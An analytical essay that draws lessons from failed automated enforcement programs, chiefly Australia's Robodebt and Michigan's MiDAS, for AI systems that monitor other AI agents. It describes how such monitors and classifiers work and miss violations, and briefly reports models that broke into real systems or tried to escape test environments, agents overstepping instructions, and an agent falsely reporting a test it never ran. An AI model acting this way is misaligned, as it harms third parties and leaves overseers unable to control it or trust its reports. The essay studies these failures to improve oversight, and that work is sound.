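# What failed automated enforcement programs teach about AI systems overseeing other AI systems

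## How automated enforcement and AI monitoring work

An automated enforcement program detects suspected rule-breaking by machine and then starts or imposes a consequence, such as a debt notice or a closed account. Governments have run such programs for more than sixty years. In 1963 an Ohio newspaper warned tax cheats about a new "robot" at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) describes how clerks in Philadelphia punched taxpayers' data onto cards and copied it to magnetic tape. The agency flew the tape to West Virginia, where a computer checked it against a master file and listed the people who owed money or whose data looked suspicious. Welfare agencies soon did the same with their own records. In 1977 a federal department compared the government's payroll with lists of welfare recipients to find employees drawing improper payments, according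 to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for the US Congress.

An AI monitor is an AI system that similarly reviews what another AI system or its user does, and flags or blocks what looks harmful or forbidden. AI companies want such monitors because their models now work as agents, running commands and editing files for hours at a time, and no staff could read everything they do. Several of the automated government programs failed badly and left long public records of how. Whether those records can help people who build AI monitors depends on how similar the two kinds of system are.

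### From rule to appeal

Automated enforcement and AI monitoring share most of their parts. The parts are a rule, a detector that looks for breaches, a flag, a notice to the accused, a human review, a sanction and an appeal. Real systems leave some of these out or change their order.

In an invented example, Ana works in a warehouse for the first five weeks of the year at $1,300 a week. She then loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Each week she claims, she truthfully reports that she earned nothing.

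The rule in Ana's state requires claimants to report their earnings and treats deliberately hiding them as fraud. The detector is a computer program that compares claimants' reports with employers' reports. Ana's employer reports her wages once a quarter, as a single total of $6,500. The program divides that total evenly over thirteen weeks and finds eight weeks in which Ana apparently earned $500 but reported zero. It then flags her file, which means it marks the case as one that may break the rule, before anyone has established that it does. At this point the agency knows only that the program's weekly figure differs from the one Ana reported.

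The agency then gives notice by sending a questionnaire to a web account that Ana has not opened since her benefits ended. She has two weeks to answer. If she sees the questionnaire, and it lists the weeks in dispute, she can settle the matter with one pay slip. Human review could also settle it if an officer calls the warehouse and asks for the weekly payroll. If neither happens, the agency imposes the sanction. Ana must repay eight weeks of benefits plus a penalty, which the agency takes from her next tax refund. She can appeal if she learns of the decision before the deadline.

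The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* describes a similar chain in MiDAS, the system Michigan used to find unemployment fraud. A flag led to a questionnaire, then to a decision by "logic trees" (fixed series of if-then questions), then to a notice and to collection. People could take over most of the stages, but the computer could complete all of them on its own.

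United States federal law had required a more careful procedure decades earlier. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many comparisons of records for federal benefit programs. As Ortiz explains, it requires agencies to tell people their data will be compared this way, to verify a match before cutting anyone's payments, and to let people contest the information. Congress exempted several uses, including some matching for tax administration.

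Suppose Ana never answers the questionnaire. An agency that carries the burden of proof would still have to show that she earned money in those eight weeks and hid it, but an agency that treats silence as an admission would not. The second agency practises burden reversal, which means the accused must disprove a flag instead of the enforcer having to prove it. Michigan's software worked this way. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that a claimant's failure to return the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. Burden reversal does more harm when the flag is harder to disprove. It is a nuisance for someone who still has last month's pay slip, but much worse for someone asked about wages from six years ago.

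Agencies use the phrase "human review" loosely. Here it means that a person with the time, information and authority to overturn the machine's decision examines the case. An officer cannot clear Ana if she sees only the $500 average, has two minutes per case, or needs a supervisor's approval for every reversal. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) finds the usual remedy of putting a "human in the loop" unsatisfactory for roughly this reason, since the resulting review is not always meaningful.

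One example of an AI monitor is in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running commands, but users who saw many requests stopped reading them closely, a decline called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) that approves commands in the user's place. Its rules list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion or switching off logs, and a few exceptions. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no check. Most other actions go through a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

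In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The only sanction is that the command does not run. The agent receives notice of the reason for the denial and an instruction to look for a safer way. A person becomes involved only after three denials in a row or twenty in one session, and if no person is connected, the process stops. There is no formal appeal, but the agent can try something else and the user can give explicit permission.

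The system therefore imposes the sanction before any human review. That would be the scandal in Ana's case, but here it does little damage because a blocked command can run later. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier sees, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. This is a sensible precaution when a malicious web page may have hijacked the agent, though it would be outrageous for a benefits agency to refuse on principle to hear the accused.

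### Counting the errors

Suppose that Ana's state checks 100,000 claimants, of whom 500 really did hide earnings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hid earnings | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Innocent | 4,650 | 94,850 | 99,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, here 4,650 out of 99,500, or about 4.7%. The miss rate (also called the false negative rate) is the share of real violations that it does not flag, here 150 out of 500, or 30%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 350 out of 5,000, or 7%.

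Even if 93% of a system's flags are wrong, it may have flagged fewer than 5% of innocent claimants, because the first figure is a share of all flags and the second is a share of all innocent claimants. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Michigan's system had been wrong in 93% of the fraud findings the state had reviewed. That figure doesn't show what share of honest claimants the system accused. A claimant who wonders whether an accusation is coming should look at the false positive rate, the share of innocent claimants who are flagged. An officer deciding how far to trust a flag needs the precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are among all the cases checked. If the detector stays the same, its precision falls as violations become rarer.

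Designers can usually lower one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. Adding the reasoning step cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of oversteps missed to 17%. These figures are not enough to calculate the monitor's precision because they don't include how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

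### Who pays for a wrong flag

A false positive rate of 0.4% may be trivial or appalling, depending on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. AI oversees AI in three main arrangements, and a wrong flag harms different parties in each.

A company can monitor its own agents. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic described a new classifier for test environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a model tries to escape the environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors read sessions after the fact. In April 2026 Anthropic described a pipeline in which AI models screened most employees' use of its agents, further filters removed common false alarms, and researchers read about 50 session transcripts a week. A wrong flag uses some of the company's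 computing and somebody's time. In auto mode, Anthropic says, it leads to a single retry. Outside users now face these retries too, since the company made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its paid plans in August 2026. A missed violation can harm the owners of the systems that an agent breaks into, who never agreed to the arrangement.

A provider can also monitor its customers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system in which a usage policy sets the rules, and specially instructed or trained Claude models detect violations alongside human reviewers. Sanctions range from adding instructions to the model mid-conversation, to steer its answer, to closing the account. A customer who is wrongly flagged may lose access to work and tools, while the provider holds the evidence and decides the appeal, which is close to Ana's position. Anthropic (2026)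 reports that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but this is not a false positive rate, because it leaves out innocent users who kept their accounts and any who lost them and never appealed.

In the remaining arrangement, a regulator or auditor uses automated tools to monitor companies. US agencies already do this outside the AI industry. Karanicolas cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, which uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which has experimented with software that selects facilities to inspect. Such tools typically determine where an official looks, and the official still has to find the violation. A wrong flag takes up the company's staff time, adds to its legal fees, and wastes an agency inspection.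 A large company can bear this far more easily than Ana can bear a lost tax refund, but a small company may not be able to.

Tools that check AI systems in this way are at an early stage. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that they are inevitable, because AI systems are growing and changing faster than human experts can assess them by hand. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, built a set of AI agents that read a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and identify gaps under the European Union's AI Act. On nine AI systems, the agents scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of real gaps found, against 0.53 for the best rival method. The tool is meant for compliance officers, and regulators do not base sanctions on its output. An automated flag can still harm a company without a sanction. The OECD, an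 intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor that labels news stories as AI incidents or hazards. In August 2026 the monitor applied such a label to Anthropic's own disclosure that the company was holding back a risky model, in an entry titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). If companies come to expect their disclosures to be labelled this way, they have a reason to disclose less.

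### What the evidence can establish

Public inquiries and court cases give the fullest account of how a program failed. Investigators can demand internal documents and question officials under oath, so they can establish who knew what and when. But they usually begin with people who complained or whom the system accused. Reviewers who reopen a few thousand flags can estimate precision but not the miss rate, because the violations the detector missed were never flagged.

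A pilot, in which an agency tries a system on a limited number of real cases, can measure errors before they hurt many people. But staff who know that their reviews are being studied may take more care than they will after years of routine use. Experiments give the best evidence about causes. A researcher can plant a known violation among ordinary cases (a seeded test), vary how the machine presents it, and count how many reviewers catch it. Experiments cannot show how often such violations occur in real work, or whether volunteers in a study behave like officials with a backlog.

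Operating records, the logs and counts that a system produces in daily use, have the scale that experiments lack, but they omit whatever the system fails to detect or record. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search of past sessions that did not turn up an incident from January until August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, also from The Next Web, describes a worse case, in which one software setting switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic for about 50,000 outside workers for eleven months. A log from those months would have contained no flags, and a reader could easily have mistaken that for good behaviour.

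The best-known automated enforcement programs are known because they went wrong. Engstrom complains that critics keep citing Michigan's system, a crude set of if-then rules, and largely ignore tools such as the US Social Security Administration's Insight, which reads judges' draft decisions and catches mistakes in them. He is right that a collection of disasters cannot show how often automated enforcement fails. It also cannot show that a feature common to the disasters caused them, since that feature may be just as common in programs that work. It can show that a particular sequence of steps can produce false accusations in bulk, which is worth knowing before building the same sequence again. The absence of a scandal, however, is poor evidence that a program works, since Ana's state would have counted her case as a success if she had paid the debt and told nobody.

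## Inquiries into programs that removed the human decision: Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government program known as Robodebt claimed debts from about 433,000 people who had received welfare payments. It used a calculation much like the one that caught Ana, often applied to whole years of wages. Over part of the same period, Michigan ran MiDAS, the system that treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud. Both programs let a computer turn a suspicion into a demand for money without a person deciding the case. Michigan's agency later reviewed its own decisions. Australia appointed a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations.

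### Half a year's wages

Australia calculates most welfare payments by the fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in those two weeks, and the more they earned, the less they receive. The tax office instead holds the total an employer paid someone over a period the employer specifies, often the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the reported earnings with this total. If the recipient did not explain a difference, the software used income averaging, which divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's real income.

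Ben is an invented worker, and the benefit rules here are simpler than the real ones. From July to December he earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefits. His job then ends, and from January to June he earns nothing, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. By law, that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
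|---|---:|---:|
| Ben's real earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over the thirteen fortnights from January to June, the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850. Robodebt usually added a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$6,435. Ben was entitled to all of the A$6,500 he received in benefits, and the government now wants nearly that much back.

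Averaging also understates Ben's income from July to December, but he claimed nothing in those months, so he gets no credit for it. The error therefore only counts against people like him. Averaging causes no error for someone who earns the same wage all year, which may be why the method seemed reasonable to people on salaries. Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy who wrote a report for the Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings. Students are a clear example, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

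Before 2015, officials seldom averaged incomes, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the pay had been regular. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand. Just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure counts small differences along with large ones, so it doesn't measure how much money was at stake. But the comparison shows that the department knew, before any Minister had approved the plan, that averaging without such evidence rarely gave the right answer.

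### The work that officers used to do

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the tax office's figure and the recipient's was only a reason to open a file. The legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints much of the Commission's account of the older process. The department selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches each year. A compliance officer read the file, asked the recipient whether there was a simple explanation, and if there wasn't, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

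The new plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. Reviewing them at the old pace would have taken about 43 years. The department expected to finish sooner by moving the work to the recipients. A letter directed each person to a website, where they could accept the employer's figure or supply better information. If they supplied nothing, the software averaged the income and raised a debt. The department still had the legal power to demand pay records from employers, but it left recipients, who had no such power, to get the records themselves.

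Many of those people could not do it. The demands went back five years or more, but the department's website, at least when the scheme began, had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business and others were unhelpful. Some recipients didn't want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. Staff who designed the letters had also left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

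The department also had a warning that many people would not respond. In May and June 2015 it tested the process on 2,600 people, with staff doing by hand what the website would later do. About 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget plan had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but an email from that November records that the brief would not go to her. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commission could not determine whether someone had told her the results orally or withheld them from her.

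Robodebt treated silence as agreement, and the department expected most people not to respond, so it raised most of its debts by default. In September 2016 the department went from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, opening as many cases in a week as it had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

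Answering did not always help. Ben would be asked on the website to confirm that his employer had paid him A$26,000 for the year, and he might well do so because the figure is right. According to the extracts that barnoldlaw reprints, recipients who confirmed the amount got no warning that the system would then spread it over periods in which they hadn't worked. The debt notice did not explain the calculation either.

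The department defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics replied that this meant a 20% error rate, which the department denied. Neither number measures the errors, because the 20% were people the process had cleared, and the 80% included everybody who had never opened the letter and everybody with Ben's problem. To find the real precision, the department would have had to check a sample of the debts against payslips. An AI company would make the same mistake if it counted every unchallenged flag from its monitor as correct.

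### What officials did with the warnings

The Department of Social Services identified the fault in Robodebt before the program existed. The Social Security Act based payments on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November 2014 an acting director at the department, which was responsible for the policy and the legislation, wrote that his branch would not support a proposal "flawed" in this way. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes his email. The department's lawyers gave similar advice.

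Officials changed the proposal's wording but kept its method. In January 2015 a Human Services manager removed references to "smoothing", "averaging" and the need for new legislation from a draft brief for the minister. The version the minister signed in February mentioned legislative change but did not make clear why the plan needed it. By March the submission to Cabinet did not mention averaging and included an assurance that the way the government assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. In the Commission's view, the submission was likely to mislead ministers who knew nothing of the plan's history.

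After the launch, the people who could have stopped the scheme kept hearing the same objection. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor in early 2016 that the new process could not gather the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. She wrote to the head of the department a year later, and the Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice and gave him a new opinion, written that January, which supported averaging as a "last resort". When his staff pressed for earlier advice, the officials handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report that April accepted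 that the system raised accurate debts on the information available to it. Ministers and departments cited this report for the next two years whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

Appeals did not stop Robodebt. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, repeatedly set debts aside because averaged income could not prove that a person owed money. Human Services corrected those cases as directed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the decisions, although an appeal might have produced a ruling with wider force. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the next person with the same argument had to start again. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, which the department paid for but never had finalised.

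Two women's cases in the Federal Court forced the government to address whether income averaging was lawful. Five days after the first woman, Ms Masterton, filed her case in February 2019, the department recalculated her debt. Government lawyers then advised that the department could either defend averaging in court or reduce her debt to nil on other evidence and hope that the case would end. The department chose the second option. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The opinion, delivered in September, went against the scheme. In November the government settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone.

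The Commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a Human Services manager, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. The other, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

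One of the four was Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed within a few weeks. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the new report clears him of misleading Cabinet. But the anti-corruption investigators asked only whether particular conduct was seriously corrupt, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

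Robodebt already had several reviewers, the safeguard that people worried about automated oversight often propose adding. They were in-house lawyers, outside lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman. Most of them found the fault or came close to it, but none had both the full facts and the power to stop the program.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, taking it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. In 2020 it promised to refund what people had paid and to cancel the remaining debts.

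The harm was not only financial. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, could not say how many, and the Commission accepted that the number would be hard to collect.

Robodebt also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to build, run and dismantle, a net loss of A$565 million. Much of the expense came from the online system, which was meant to save money but worked so badly that the department had to take on many temporary staff to answer people's questions.

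The first class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers, that supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, claimants would have had to show that officials knew the scheme was unlawful, or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew or did not care that it would probably harm people. The claim never went to trial because the government agreed in 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more. Justice Beach, who called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

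Of the new money, A$475 million is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost of Robodebt to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. People who repaid a debt based only on averaged income can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment that may bring them more. Close relatives of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and the relative became mentally ill as a result.

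People who answered the first letter with their own income records get nothing from the settlement, because the department calculated any debt from those records rather than from averaged income. Some of them objected that they had done nothing wrong and had still gone through the anguish. Justice Beach said he understood the point but approved the settlement. The burden of disproving a flag is easy to overlook, because no false debt remains to be counted.

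### How MiDAS found fraud

Robodebt generated claims that people owed money, and MiDAS went further by issuing findings of fraud. According to Government Technology, MiDAS issued these findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases dating back as far as 2007.

Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who had a part-time job while she drew unemployment benefit. Michigan required her to report her pay every week, but her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that. Her employer had reported what she actually earned in each week. If she earned $300 one week and $100 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for each, which gives the right total but the wrong figure for both weeks. MiDAS classified her reports as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she learned the details of the claim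 against her only at the very end.

The Australian government averaged people's pay and accused them when the result did not match what they had reported. Martin did the averaging herself, in good faith, and Michigan accused her over the resulting mismatch. Both mismatches were real, but they showed only that two sets of records divided time differently.

To show that a mismatch like Martin's is fraud, an agency must also establish that she received money she was not entitled to and that she did so intentionally. The first is mostly arithmetic if the agency has good weekly records. The second requires a judgement about what the claimant knew and intended, and MiDAS had very little to base it on. Its evidence was a questionnaire, which the claimant might have answered badly or never seen.

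The state treated accused claimants as if it had proved they were dishonest. They had to repay the benefits with penalties and interest, and the state seized tax refunds to collect. Some faced criminal charges, which the state had begun to drop by summer 2017, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). MIRS News Service reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and that people had connected the growth to MiDAS. Even if nobody planned this growth, an agency that gains money from its accusations has less reason to check whether they are true.

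Claimants sued the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in federal court, and the two sides reached an agreement in February 2017. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement as making binding the practices the agency had adopted when it stopped automatic findings in August 2015. Deadline Detroit reports that claimants also brought a class action against the companies that had built the roughly $45 million system. Michigan kept using MiDAS but required staff to review every accusation of fraud. In 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that people still called him every day with problems like the old ones. Because his callers are people who need a lawyer, the calls can't show how common those problems were, but they suggest that the review requirement had not ended them.

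### Three error rates

MiDAS is best known for a 93% error rate, which comes from a partial review. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and by late 2016 the state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The state finished a wider review in August 2017. The final figures, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are lower and much less widely known.

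| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| First review (2016), computer only | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review (2017), computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review (2017), computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final review (2017), both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The final figure for fully automated findings is therefore 85%. If the 40,195 include all the cases from the first review, and their outcomes did not change, the state must have reversed about 74% of the remainder. The error rate would then have been higher in the first batch than in the rest, and the widely quoted figure from that review would overstate the system's overall error rate, though 85% is still terrible.

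These percentages measure how often a finding of *fraud* was wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. In others, as in Ana's situation, the employer had reported wages for the quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. So MiDAS was better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. In many of the cases where the fraud finding was indefensible, the agency would have been justified in sending a letter asking for the money back, without a penalty or accusation.

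The agency also reviewed its own work while politicians and the press were demanding reversals. The review excluded the 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal. Like any review limited to flagged cases, it can't be used to calculate a miss rate or a false positive rate.

The error rate was 85% without an investigator and 44% with one. Adding an investigator may have cut the rate roughly in half, but if both groups started with the same mix of cases, the investigators would have had to be very accurate. Out of every 1,000 flags, 850 would be wrong and 150 right. For wrong flags to make up only 44% of the remaining fraud findings, investigators would have had to clear about 732 of the 850 innocent people, or 86%, and none of the 150 guilty ones.

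The other possibility is that investigators cleared hardly anybody and received cases that were more likely to involve real fraud. The agency did not assign cases at random. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the second group as cases that later included staff involvement "and contact with the claimant". Claimants who never saw a questionnaire sent to an old web account could be found to have committed fraud just because they didn't reply. Cases without contact would therefore include more false findings even if the investigators added nothing. The figures fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

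Human involvement did not make a fraud finding reliable. A person took part in 22,589 of these cases, and the agency still withdrew 44% of the resulting fraud findings when it reviewed them. Michigan could have measured how much investigators contributed by sending them a random share of its flags and counting how many they cleared. Companies that have people review flags from AI monitors can do this with little effort, and experiments on reviewers use the same basic design.

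### Michigan's opposite failure

A few years later, the same agency made the opposite error, paying up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. Fraud Manager, a tool that detects anomalies in claims so that staff can review them before payment, was off for some of that time. The governor then ordered the agency to use it or a similar tool consistently.

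The first failure may have led to the second, if disgrace over false accusations made the agency afraid to accuse anybody and criminals took advantage. But the sequence of events alone doesn't show this; it would take evidence about who switched the tool off and why. The pandemic brought a flood of new claims and strong pressure to pay them quickly, so an agency with no scandal in its past might have switched it off too.

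The two tools also did different jobs. MiDAS punished people after the state had paid them, while Fraud Manager could hold up a suspicious claim until somebody looked at it. Wrongly holding a claim still hurts, since a person who has just lost a job may need the money that week, but the agency can correct the mistake by paying. Michigan could therefore have been much more cautious about findings of fraud without weakening its checks on outgoing payments. Companies that run AI monitors can likewise let a monitor pause an action on weak evidence and still require strong evidence before they close anybody's account.

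### Was the policy or the automation at fault?

Anton van den Hengel, who directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, blames the policy. In an email quoted in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021), he wrote that the technology did its job well but the government had asked it "to do something daft". The same article quotes Whiteford, who thinks the outcome was foreseeable and the failure was intentional rather than the result of design mistakes. After the Commission reported, van den Hengel added in the Centre's *ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (2023) that Robodebt had involved no AI, only human decisions whose effects automation had magnified.

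*Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023) treats the scheme as a failed IT project. Some of the disagreement over whether technology failed is about what counts as technology. Henman's *The computer says 'DEBT'* separately examines how well the debt algorithm served its purpose, its role in public administration, its effect on citizens and its role in politics. This separation is useful because someone who says that Robodebt was not a failure of technology may mean only that the computer divided the numbers correctly, and automating the process could still have done harm.

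The Commission's findings give the policy view considerable support. The lawyers objected to averaging, and their objection would have applied equally if a clerk had done the calculation by hand. The scheme also produced false debts in two periods when staff were part of the process. From July 2015, before the website existed, staff handled cases by hand under the same rule, and the use of averaging rose dramatically. In early 2017, after the public outcry, the minister had the department restore a manual step before it raised any debt based on averaging. Averaging still contributed to between 52% and 66% of debts in each of the following financial years.

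Before 2015, compliance officers obtained pay records from employers and could drop a case when the records explained the discrepancy. The staff in the later manual versions of Robodebt worked in a process that accepted the average as proof if nothing better arrived. Their work was not human review in the sense used here, because they lacked the information, and perhaps the authority, to reach a different answer. The manual versions show that adding a person to a bad process does not repair it. But the department's own 2014 comparison, in which the original officers' calculations disagreed with the averages 95% of the time, suggests that those officers were still needed.

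Van den Hengel's claim that the technology did its job is also too generous. In the extracts that barnoldlaw reprints, the Commission lists faults unrelated to averaging. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It failed to match some employers' names and so counted the same wages twice, and it mishandled particular allowances. Nobody had tested the screens with users before the launch. Someone with regular pay, for whom averaging is harmless, could still have received a false debt because a company's name appeared in two forms.

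Automation also made the policy worthwhile for the government. The promised savings depended on removing staff from most cases, and if officers had kept their old role, the government could have reviewed only a small fraction of the 866,857 mismatches. The plan ministers approved already assumed in its budget that people would do very little of the work. Van den Hengel grants that automation magnifies human decisions, and this magnification was a large part of what went wrong in a program that raised averaged debts against 99,404 people within a few months of its full launch.

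Strategic Analysis Australia's *Robo debt and digital government* argues that the Commission never really tackled the technology. That seems a little harsh, since the Commission recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, that they open the underlying rules to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit such systems. The Commission also saw why the existing remedies had failed. It called Robodebt a "massive systemic failure" on which individual rights of review "could make no impression". A tribunal that corrects one debt at a time cannot keep up with a system that produces thousands a week, particularly when the department ignores what the tribunal's reasoning implies for other people's debts.

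So the rule made Ben's debt false. Removing the officers let the department raise such debts in huge numbers and left people like Ben to disprove them. Officials who hid the legal advice kept the program running for years after they should have ended it. A more accurate computer would have made little difference. Even a fully automated system would have done much less harm if the department had been required to obtain real fortnightly pay records before raising a debt.

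Michigan's failure is harder to blame on a bad rule, because it is reasonable to penalise people who deliberately hide their earnings. MiDAS went wrong in deciding who had done so, and most of the reversals depended on intent. Complete weekly payroll data would have cleared Ana, but it would have confirmed the mismatch in Martin's reports, and somebody would still have had to ask Martin why she had halved her pay. AI monitors face the same problem when they look for deception. A log can show that an agent reported passing a test that it never ran, but even a more complete log will not always show whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

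## Inquiries into programs where people deferred to the system: Dutch childcare benefits and the Post Office

Robodebt and MiDAS took decisions away from people, but in two other scandals people still made the decisions and this did little to protect the accused. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax agency wrongly told tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefit, often because it suspected them of fraud. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Officials, investigators, lawyers and judges handled these cases, and long inquiries in both countries have examined why they stopped so few of them.

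### How Dutch officials chose whom to check

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can claim a benefit that could cover more than 90% of the bill for the poorest families. The tax agency's benefits office pays in advance, based on the parent's estimate of income and childcare hours, and settles the account after the year ends. Parents get help when the bills arrive, but if the office later finds that it paid too much, they owe the difference.

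Dutch authorities were using computers to look for welfare fraud by the mid-2000s. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) describes a system from that period that compared the water used at an address with the number of people who claimed to live there. In 2013 the benefits office introduced a risk-classification model, a program trained on past claims to find features that tended to go with errors. Each month the model scored applications, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For some years, one of its many inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

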